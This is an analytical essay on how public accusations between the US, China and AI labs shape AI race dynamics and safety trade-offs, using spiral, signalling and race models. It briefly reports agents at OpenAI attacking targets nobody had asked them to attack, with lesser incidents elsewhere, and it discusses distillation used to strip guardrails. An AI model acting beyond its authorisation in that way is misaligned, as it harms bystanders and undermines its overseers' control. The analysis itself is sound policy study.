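# Naming a rival as a threat: how public accusations shape AI competition and safety claims

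## What it means to name a rival as a threat

A public threat attribution is a public statement that a named state or organisation is a threat because of its capability, intentions, conduct or carelessness. In artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies make such statements mostly about the United States and China, and laboratories sometimes make them about each other. These statements matter because people's beliefs about a rival influence how fast they build, what they sell abroad and how long they test.

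Several public accusations came in the week of 8 to 14 September 2026. On Tuesday, three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on Saturday, Dario Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down and warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Amodei heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. On Monday, President Donald Trump responded that efforts to slow the industry were part of a conspiracy and could let China overtake the United States. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the same day. The Korea Times reported all four statements in one story, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*.

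### Four kinds of accusation, and the disclaimer

The agencies accused the companies of something they had already done, which was distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a small model on a large one because that costs far less. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported the reply from China's Commerce Ministry that companies everywhere do this, including American ones. Much of the dispute is therefore about how the companies obtained the outputs. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* lists six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) that allegedly sent requests through resellers that hid their origin and shared premium subscriptions among whole teams of developers. Such traffic leaves records, so the charge can be checked, although the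 American companies making the complaint presumably hold most of them. The agencies also wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which extends the complaint to the Chinese state, and the records are unlikely to settle whether that is true.

That same weekend, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software weaknesses at scale and carry out complex hacking. He pointed to the technology of Anthropic and of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Accusations about capability, like this one, are comparatively easy to check because outsiders with access to a model can test what it can do.

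Speakers often blur capability by reducing it to a gap claim, which states how far one competitor is ahead or behind, usually in months. Researchers at Brookings put China's best models behind the American ones by "several months or more", and Anthropic has argued that tighter American policy might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the leading country is ahead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics while China has AI at work in more factories and hospitals, and a general or a minister cannot tell from a figure in months which of the two matters.

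Accusations about intention concern what the rival wants, as when the Commerce Ministry said that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". Observers cannot measure an intention, so they have to infer it from plans, spending and past behaviour. A denial helps little, because a government would deny bad intentions whether or not it had them.

Accusing a rival of carelessness means claiming that it will cause an accident. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.) This is a forecast, and its contrast with US companies is weaker than it looks. Earlier in the same essay, Amodei describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacking targets nobody had asked them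 to attack, and he concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A narrower charge of carelessness is easier to test. For example, in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, Amodei discussed how DeepSeek's model would generate information about bioweapons, which anyone with access to the model can check.

Most real statements mix these kinds of charge. Amodei's passage goes on to say that even if the Chinese projects avoid the alignment risks, they will be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". A Chinese laboratory that improved its safety work would answer the charge of carelessness, but the charge of capability would remain or grow stronger. In April 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios began with conduct and moved on to capability and carelessness. According to Axios' *U.S.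 accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he said that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones, and that it can strip away their guardrails.

A disclaimer, the opposite of an attribution, is a public statement that a party or its rival lacks a capability or intention. On the day of the agencies' announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent combined a disclaimer with an accusation when he told an audience in Dallas, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Four days later, Amodei cited Bessent as agreeing with him that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The two positions are compatible, since a Chinese lead could be dangerous even if it will never happen. But a listener who believes it will never happen has less reason to hurry than one who believes in the danger.

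Someone can also play down the threat from a rival and still argue for restrictions. When DeepSeek's cheap and capable models caused alarm in early 2025, Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that many of the claims about their threat to American leadership were "greatly overstated". He also argued that the episode made export controls more important than before. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here mainly advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.

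### Who is listening

The rival is among the first to hear the accusation. A reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about Amodei's essay two days after he published it. The audience includes researchers as well as officials. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog that he especially did not want Anthropic to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He compared the prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* calls the comparison abhorrent and suggests that Liu probably thought it a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

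Voters and legislators at home hear these accusations with different concerns in mind. Trump's posts that Monday dealt as much with public anger over data centres as with China, and he used China to discredit that anger. In The National's *Trump says only AI regulation needed is 'high IQ' president* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders called the industry's new caution "a start" and demanded that AI development be slowed. Vice President JD Vance was suspicious of companies that beg for regulation, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

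Allies and third countries also have a stake. Kumari (2026), writing from New Delhi in *AI slow down*, observes that other countries may have less say over the rules if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a contest. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to a Singapore newspaper, worries that harsh descriptions of an adversary can harden the public in allied countries against working with it. He cites a study that supports this but admits that it covered the public, not the leaders who make the decisions.

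Investors may also hear a warning about a product's power as a description of its value. Anthropic was preparing its first public sale of shares when the essay appeared. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) interprets the essay in light of that sale, the company's lead over its competitors and a claimed market of 30 trillion dollars. The warning could still be true, and nobody outside the company can say how much the share sale influenced it. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found interpretations of the essay ranging from a marketing ploy to a proposal that was nowhere near enough.

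The speaker's own staff also belong on this list. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned shortly before the essay, writing in a resignation letter that many people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who believe that and stay need a reason to keep working, and a dangerous rival is one. Amodei gives this reason early in his essay, where he writes that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Liu gave much the same reason from the other side, writing that other companies' models would still develop if he slacked off.

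A speaker cannot address these audiences separately, because the text is public, translation takes only hours, and journalists take one party's words to the other and ask for a reply. An argument that persuades one audience may therefore put off another. To keep export controls in place, Amodei has to convince Washington that China is dangerous, but the last step of his plan is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, and for that somebody has to persuade Beijing to take part. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said that, from the Chinese side, the United States appears to ask for cooperation on safety while restricting access to chips, and it is unclear what that cooperation would consist of.

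### Cheap talk, costly signals and arms races

Whether these listeners should believe a claim depends partly on what the speaker gave up or risked to make it. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by sending it, whether it is true or false. Bessent's "never" is a fair example, since he could have said it in Dallas whatever he knew about Chinese laboratories. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want the same thing, but rivals often don't.

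A costly signal is an action that is informative because a sender with other intentions would lose too much by imitating it. Amodei's essay contains one candidate among many statements that would be easy to imitate. Anthropic committed, without waiting for others, to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents. A company that planned to cut corners on safety would not want evaluators to have that access. How much the commitment reveals depends on how much the evaluators get to see, and Anthropic had not yet carried it out when the essay was published.

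Export controls cost the country that imposes them some sales, so they are evidence that its government takes the threat seriously. But they also hold the rival back, and the rival may reasonably read them as evidence of hostility. The cost alone is therefore not enough to establish what the controls mean.

The most common name for the AI contest is an arms race, in which one side builds weapons and the other tries to match it. James Lewis of CEPA, a policy institute, traces the term's prominence to the naval competition between Britain and its European rivals in the late nineteenth century. He thinks it fits AI badly and that people mostly use it when they want more spending or want to criticise whoever is in office. Anyone could count battleships, but there are so many statistics about AI, and so little agreement on which of them matter, that a careful selection will support almost any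 story. Lewis adds that private firms seeking profit do most of the building, and that AI is a software tool, not a weapon.

His argument about counting has held up better than his argument about weapons. OpenAI's agents carried out real attacks in July 2026, though the damage was small, and both Amodei and Chen Yixin now write about AI as a means of attack. But there is still no agreed unit for measuring who is "ahead", so a public claim about who is winning is harder to refute than a claim about the size of a fleet.

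### Where the worry about race language began

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) first set out the concern that talk of a race might itself be dangerous. They assess the risks of such talk separately from those of an actual race. The dangers they name include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict.

An actual race leads directly to those dangers, because a developer that expects a rival to finish first will save time on whatever does not make its model more capable, and testing is an obvious place to cut. The story of a race can lead to them even before anyone is racing. A government that merely believes it is behind may start a crash programme or turn down talks, which gives its rival a real reason to respond. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh saw genuine changes behind the story, with research groups competing for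 a limited pool of talent and China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership, and they looked for other ways of describing the rush that would encourage collaboration.

The distinction makes it hard to prove that a statement did harm. One has to show that people acted on the statement and would not have done the same on seeing the rival's actual progress, but the statement and evidence of the progress usually appear together.

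In 2020 a group of researchers tried to measure how common the language was. They searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence outlet Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They marked every passage that described AI development as a race between governments or companies, counting phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". They also recorded whether each passage's purpose was to explain the state of the world, to argue for changing it, or to criticise the comparison itself.

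The number of articles with such language grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory, though a growing share were meant to argue for change or criticise the comparison. In the United States, the people who most often used the language to argue for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out.

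The early peak is a little surprising, because Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to China to 2017, when China's State Council published its plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. If both findings hold, race language made up its largest share of AI coverage before China had become the usual opponent, and some of it was about firms bidding for the same engineers. The researchers called their results provisional, and three English-language publications are a small sample. Counting phrases also cannot show whether any reader in Beijing or Washington acted because of them.

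## How the named rival reads the statement

A government named as a threat has to work out what the accusation reveals about the accuser. The accuser may be frightened and willing to settle for being left alone, or it may want dominance and be preparing its public for the effort. Political scientists have studied this problem since the Cold War, mostly in relation to weapons, and their models specify fairly exactly when hostile words lead a rival to build faster.

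### Spiral and deterrence

In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of how threats work. In the spiral model, both sides want safety and would leave each other alone if they felt secure. A threat does harm because the threatened side takes precautions, the other side mistakes them for aggression, and each round leaves both less safe. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand, and mildness does harm because that side treats a concession as weakness and asks for more. The same accusation can therefore be a mistake against a rival that wants safety and a sensible warning to one that wants to expand.

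Spirals often grow out of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so the other side responds in kind. Jervis argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that without an international sovereign to enforce agreements, even states that are content with what they have find it hard to reach goals they share. This can happen without anyone being mistaken. In lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera describes a state that knows its measures threaten others and will probably provoke them, but sees no other way to be secure. He distinguishes this from spirals that begin with a misperception, as when a government threatens a rival because it wrongly expects the rival to give way.

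Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the dilemma to AI. If the first country to build an AI far more capable than people could dominate the rest, each country has reason to fear the others' progress, whatever they intend. They discuss a 2024 plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which the United States would race to a healthy lead, use part of it to work on safety, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that the plan assumes the United States could either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government, and officials in Beijing could hardly read that as defensive, even if supporters can describe it as a plan for safety.

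Both models have historical examples. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, argued that each side had taken the other's arms purchases as hostile acts, and that an intensifying arms race and a web of alliances followed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), cite his account as a prominent example of war resulting from mistrust. The usual example for the other model is the 1930s. The political science blog Good Authority argues that Neville Chamberlain should have paid more attention to Hitler's rearmament and expansionist rhetoric. Governments can also try to deter an attack that nobody is planning. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, counts Nikita Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba as such a case, because they were meant to prevent an American attempt at regime change that he believed was coming.

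The two situations are hard to tell apart while they are unfolding. Van Evera, in his notes on the two models (also at MIT OpenCourseWare), suggests asking whether the other state has large aims beyond those it declares, and whether it sees itself as an aggressor. A state that knows it is an aggressor will usually assume that others know too, and will infer weakness from any concession. But some aggressors do not know it. Van Evera's example is Germany under Wilhelm II, which he thinks forgot each act of aggression as soon as it was over. He suggests that appeasement may be safer with a state like that.

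A rival's build-up after a threat is poor evidence of what it wants, because a frightened state and an expansionist one would both build. Its behaviour before anyone threatened it is more useful evidence. Its response when the other side holds back is also useful, since a state seeking security then has reason to slow down, while an expansionist one has reason to press on. Governments can also examine whether a programme makes sense for defence alone. This test works well for coastal forts but badly for AI, because the same data centre can serve paying customers and the armed forces.

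Anyone weighing this evidence also has to overcome the attribution error, a common bias in which states blame circumstances for their own aggressive behaviour but not for other states'. Van Evera lists it in his notes on misperception, again at MIT OpenCourseWare. An American official may know that a colleague wrote a fierce speech about China to please a Senate committee, and still take a Chinese general's speech at face value.

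### How one statement changes a belief

Suspicion can grow without any bias. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, modeled an arms race in which each state is unsure what the other wants and how much the other fears it. The states revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much evidence should change a belief. Kydd found that a military build-up can rationally make the other side more afraid, and that weak states, and states for which racing and war would be expensive, are especially likely to hold back to show they mean no harm.

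States in Kydd's model reveal their motives by arming or not arming. The example below replaces the arms build-up with a public statement and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the rival thinks the speaker is a security-seeker, which wants only safety, with probability 0.7 and an expansionist with probability 0.3. Security-seekers make hostile statements half the time, and expansionists make them 90 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such speakers, 35 of the 70 security-seekers and 27 of the 30 expansionists would make the statement, for a total of 62. After hearing it, the rival's confidence that the speaker is a security-seeker falls from 0.7 to 35/62, or about 0.56.

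Whether the fall matters depends on what the rival stands to gain or lose. Suppose these are its payoffs:

| | Speaker restrains | Speaker races |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Rival races** | 3 | 2 |

The rival likes mutual restraint best and fears being the only one to hold back. It expects a security-seeker to show restraint and an expansionist to race. If *q* is the probability that the speaker is a security-seeker, restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Restraint is worth more only if *q* is above two thirds. By lowering *q* from 0.7 to 0.56, a single statement makes a government that prefers mutual restraint race, without any error in its reasoning.

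The result depends on the rival's initial confidence. A rival that began at 0.8 would fall to about 0.69 after the same statement and would continue to show restraint, so the statement does harm mainly when the rival was already close to the threshold. Silence would have raised the rival's confidence to about 0.92, because 38 of the 100 speakers say nothing hostile and 35 of those are security-seekers.

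All of this follows from the gap between 50 and 90 per cent. Suppose both types of speaker attack the rival 90 per cent of the time, because both have elections to win and budgets to defend. Then security-seekers make up the same share of those who speak as of the whole group, so the rival's confidence stays at 0.7. Even if the rates differed, with expansionists at 90 per cent, the rival would still show restraint as long as security-seekers made hostile statements more than about 77 per cent of the time. A Chinese official who believes that every American candidate criticises China should therefore learn little from one more speech. But the official has to know about the domestic reasons for such speeches and give them proper weight, which the attribution error makes less likely.

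The example stops after one move, but a spiral needs at least two. The accuser now sees its rival racing. It could discount this if it knew its own words were the cause, but it doesn't know how frightened the rival is, and racing out of fear looks much like racing out of ambition. So the accuser's confidence in its rival falls too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call uncertainty about the other side's beliefs "misunderstanding". They distinguish it from "mistrust", which is uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, and "misperception", which is imperfect observation of its actions. A hostile statement increases mistrust, and secrecy about AI projects adds misperception.

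### A third party with a public message

The person making the accusation is often outside the government. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström study whether such a person can start a conflict just by talking. Two governments each choose a hostile or a mild action. A hostile action could mean accumulating weapons, sending soldiers to disputed territory or bargaining aggressively. Only the government itself knows how much of a burden hostility would be to it. If the burden is small enough, it always chooses hostility, and if the burden is large enough, it never does. Moderates fall in between, and their choice depends on what they expect from the other side.

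The third player is an extremist in the first government's country who knows that government's cost and can only send a public message, which is cheap talk. Everyone knows that a hawkish extremist wants the home government to be hostile and the foreign government to be mild.

The extremist's message works by changing what the foreign government expects, even though listeners know the extremist is biased and the home government learns nothing new about itself. In equilibrium, the extremist sends a provocation only when the home government is a wavering moderate, one that would otherwise stay mild but will turn hostile if it expects hostility. The foreign government understands this, so it expects the home government to be hostile and turns hostile itself, unless it is the type that never does. The home government anticipates this and turns hostile, so both governments' fears turn out to be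 correct.

The mathematics shows when this is possible. Baliga and Sjöström write *d* for the loss from being mild while the other side is hostile, and *μ* for the gain from being hostile while the other side is mild. If a government's cost of hostility is *c*, and the other side is hostile with probability *p*, then choosing hostility instead of mildness brings a net gain of

*μ* − *c* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

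If *d* is larger than *μ*, the gain rises with *p*, so hostile actions encourage each other. Economists call these actions strategic complements. If *d* is smaller than *μ*, the gain falls as *p* rises, so hostility on one side makes the other more inclined to back down, and the actions are strategic substitutes. The rival in the earlier table falls under the first case, because subtracting 4 from each of its payoffs gives the form that Baliga and Sjöström use, with *μ* = 1, *c* = 2 and *d* = 4.

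To see how much a message could do with these values, suppose, again purely for illustration, that each government's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 8. Without an extremist, a government turns hostile if its cost is 1.6 or less, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and both stay mild 64 per cent of the time. Adding the extremist lowers that 64 per cent to about 54. The provocation occurs in only about 11 per cent of cases, when the home government's cost lies between roughly 1.6 and 2.5. The home government then always turns hostile, and the foreign government does so half the time. A provocation at home would turn a government with a cost of 2, like the rival in the earlier table, from mild to hostile.

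Some of the harm comes when the extremist stays quiet. The foreign government infers from the silence that the home government is not a wavering moderate. That rules out many of the governments that would have stayed mild, so the foreign government becomes slightly more hostile. Baliga and Sjöström prove that every type of government on both sides would do better without the extremist, including hawkish home governments, because they too would prefer a mild opponent.

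A hawkish extremist is powerless when hostility from one government discourages hostility from the other. Any message that made the foreign government more hostile would make the home government back down, which is the opposite of what the extremist wants. A pacifist can have an effect in this case, because a peace rally signals that the home government will give way, and the foreign government takes advantage of that.

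One of Baliga and Sjöström's examples is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000. Sharon then led Israel's opposition party, Likud, and his visit helped upend the government's peace talks, according to Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012). Another example is the attacks on India by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. They read those attacks as moderately good news about Pakistan's leaders, since the agency would have had little reason to provoke India if it had thought the leaders were already set on conflict. By the same logic, a hawkish campaign can suggest that the government at home is undecided.

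### Whether AI fits the model

Which case AI resembles depends largely on what people believe about coming second. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI could dominate all the others will expect a very large loss from holding back alone, probably larger than any gain from racing alone. That person will want to race more if the rival seems more likely to race, so hostile actions encourage each other. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2016) presents a later bargaining model and finds that hostile actions discourage each other if conflict is very costly or if moving first brings only a small advantage, but many people in the AI debate believe that this advantage is enormous.

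The harm from conflict is harder to judge. If two racing programmes would probably end with nobody in control of the result, the 2 for mutual racing in the earlier table might fall below 0. Restraint would then be the rival's better choice whatever the speaker did, and no accusation could push a rival that believed this into racing. But governments may not believe it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. They also quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

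On balance, AI looks more like a case where hostility encourages hostility, at least among governments that take AGI seriously but are less concerned about losing control of it. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. Their forecast would fail if Chinese leaders saw little advantage in being first or expected to copy whatever the winner built.

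An AI company has some of what the extremist needs. Executives of frontier developers meet American officials and may know better than Chinese officials how firmly the US government intends to race. Chinese officials also pay attention to what these executives say in public, as the foreign ministry's complaint about Amodei's essay showed. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying on the Chinese threat comes from the technology industry. They compare the industry to earlier groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in competition, and that exaggerated foreign threats.

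A lobbyist of that kind, however, tries to persuade the home government directly by telling it something about the rival, whereas the extremist in the model tells it nothing new and succeeds only by alarming the foreign government. Baliga and Sjöström also assume that everyone knows what the speaker wants, but Amodei's aims are less clear, because he wants both to restrict China and eventually to coordinate with it. Finally, a frontier developer builds the technology itself, so when its chief executive calls China a danger, Chinese readers learn something about what the company is likely to do, as well as what Washington might do.

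A company has more influence if foreigners cannot tell its views from the government's. Baliga and Sjöström describe American naval patrols that returned to the Tonkin Gulf in January 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably could not tell whether the highest level in Washington had approved the patrols. After the 2008 Mumbai attack, by contrast, Indian officials clearly distinguished Pakistan's civilian government from its intelligence agency. Trump's rejection of Amodei's proposal in September 2026 likewise made it easy for Beijing to tell Amodei's views from the government's. That would be much harder if a president repeated a company's argument in a speech.

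A provocation can also misfire when extremists do not know their own government's intentions, because it may make the foreign government hostile while their own stays mild. Baliga and Sjöström find this danger greater when tensions are low. Similarly, an executive who misjudges Washington could alarm Beijing without getting the American programme the executive wanted.

### The cost of backing down

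Domestic politics would make it difficult for two governments to agree to ignore provocations, even if they understood all this. In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon argued that voters and domestic opponents punish leaders who make a public threat and then back down. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs. They make a public threat more believable than a private one, since a leader who is bluffing has more to lose, and they make the threat harder to abandon.

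Naming an enemy commits a leader to less than threatening war does, but it can work in a similar way. A president who has told voters that China must never lead in AI will have to explain any agreement that lets China catch up. Suppose the accuser faces the payoffs in the earlier table, with the roles reversed, and its leader loses 0.5 in public support by showing restraint after the accusation. Before the accusation, restraint was the better choice if the leader was more than two thirds confident that the other side would show restraint. Now the leader must be more than five sixths confident. If the loss reaches 1, restraint is never better than racing, even when the leader is certain that the other side will hold back. The rival can work this out. It can therefore learn something about what the accuser will do, even from an accusation that the leader lost nothing by making, because the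 leader would now lose support by showing restraint.

The leader who hears a provocation may also be under pressure to react aggressively. Baliga and Sjöström consider what happens if doing so makes that leader more popular, citing Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis. If the gain in popularity is larger than *d* − *μ*, and the distribution of costs meets some technical conditions, the outcome with provocations is the only equilibrium. After a provocation, there is then no peaceful agreement that both governments would have reason to keep.

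Accusations about AI may not bind leaders this tightly. Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But as Rendall and colleagues note, the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China under certain conditions. Few voters follow chip policy closely enough to punish a leader for loosening controls, and the leader can describe the sales as a success. A leader would find it harder to abandon a specific public promise, such as a ban on selling a named chip, than a general claim that China is dangerous.

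### Why words might matter when rivals can watch budgets

The chip sales also support the more basic objection that a serious government watches what its rival buys and builds and pays little attention to speeches. Kydd's theory supports this view. States in his model signal through their choice of armaments, and he remarks that a concession with no military value would be cheap talk, which an aggressive state would also readily offer. A hostile speech is just as easy to make. A Chinese planner who studied export policy instead of speeches would see a less determined opponent, and Rendall and colleagues treat the loosened controls as evidence that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

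In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager argues that even a purely verbal threat can be informative, because it risks changing how the other side sees the speaker's intentions. A government that feels threatened may arm or look for allies, so a speaker who wants to avoid this has a reason to stay quiet. In one of his cases, Bismarck correctly judged how Russia would respond to his diplomacy. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary, and Trager argues that earlier theories of signalling fail to explain why.

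Trager's argument gives a reason why security-seekers might make hostile statements less often than expansionists, as the worked example assumed. The argument is strongest when the speaker has little to gain at home. If a hostile statement about China wins votes or contracts, a security-seeker may accept the risk of alarming Beijing, and Beijing again learns little from the statement about what the speaker wants.

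Budgets are also less informative about AI than about weapons, partly because of the counting problem James Lewis raised. An analyst in Beijing can see in satellite pictures that an American company is building a data centre, but not what the company will train there. Public statements influence the analyst's guess. The same export rule looks different after a speech about keeping chips out of weapons than after one about permanent American dominance. An American analyst has a similar problem judging Chinese restraint, because a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips may look cautious when it has no choice.

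Kydd's notes describe how Kaiser Wilhelm II worsened relations with Britain by telling a *Daily Telegraph* reporter that Germany was building its navy against Japan. The British had the German shipbuilding figures, judged his claim against them, and trusted him less afterwards.

Theory cannot settle how large such effects are. *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, a dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, counts harsh rhetoric among the provocative actions that might draw the United States into an unwanted war, but says that international relations research lacks a coherent theory of provocation. The models do suggest that a routine attack on China by a politician who makes one every week should change little in Beijing. An accusation should matter more when it comes from someone who has authority over the programme and has usually been mild, especially if a new budget or export rule soon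 follows.

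## How claims about the gap change speed and caution

Two developers in a race must each decide how much time to spend on testing and safeguards. The decision depends partly on how far ahead or behind a developer believes it is, and partly on how bad it thinks a win by its rival would be. Public statements can change both beliefs. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this decision, which other researchers have since extended.

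### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

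Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's win than its own. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's safe and successful AI as bad as a disaster. Above 1, it would prefer the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave such cases out, but people have talked that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

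Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, so the lead is 0.4. Enmity is 0.8, and both teams know these values. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which gives it almost a 30 per cent chance of success. Letting the leader win would be worth only (1 − 0.8) × 0.7, or 0.14, to the follower, so it overtakes.

The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.5, the point at which the follower no longer gains by overtaking. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to just below 0.1, which would make winning worth slightly less than 0.1 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. The leader finishes first, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

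In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. These are the resulting chances of disaster:

| Lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.8 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 80% | 88% | 90% |
| **0.2** | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| **0.4** | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| **0.8** | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A public claim about the gap can change how large a lead the teams think there is. Suppose the real lead is 0.4, enmity is 0.8, and a campaign about a closing gap convinces both teams that the lead is only 0.2. The leader cuts its safety from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent, although neither team has become more capable. The units are arbitrary, and the percentages illustrate the possible effect of such a claim rather than forecast it.

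Overestimating the lead is also a mistake. If the real lead is 0.2 but the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader keeps its safety at 0.5, and a follower who knows the real lead can overtake it by setting its own safety just below 0.3. This error lowers the leader's payoff by 0.19, while underestimating the lead lowers it by 0.25. A leader therefore can't protect itself simply by assuming that the rival is right behind.

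A public threat attribution affects enmity because it describes how bad the rival's win would be. In the table, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about 8 percentage points to the risk when the lead is 0.1, but 30 points when the lead is 0.4. Teams that are almost level take high risks whatever their enmity. Hostile words add more risk when the leader has room to be careful, and they add none once the lead exceeds the higher level of enmity.

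Armstrong and colleagues give both teams the same enmity, but in the calculation above only the follower's enmity limits how careful the leader can be. So an American accusation would make a leading American developer less careful if it made the Chinese follower more hostile, or if the developer believed it had. When the teams don't know who is ahead, each team's own enmity also affects its caution, because each is choosing how much risk to accept to avoid losing.

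The formula also supports Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety. But the leader becomes more careful only if its lead grows proportionally faster than enmity. If a country widened its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and this raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, its safety level would fall from 0.4 to 0.375. The leader must also want to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligent system would be properly aligned.

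### Whether it helps to know where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was. In the second, each team knows only its own capability. In the third, every team knows the capabilities of all the teams.

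A team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

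Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it needs to cut corners. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the most dangerous races are those in which every team is weak. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from races in which the top two are close, even if both are strong. When skill matters a great deal, races among only weak teams become rare but close races remain fairly common, so full knowledge is the riskiest case in the bottom row.

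The higher score always wins in this model, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore let the weaker side win some of the time. If one side's score is higher by *d*, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.2, the leading side wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if it is 5, and 98 per cent if it is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which *m* is infinite.

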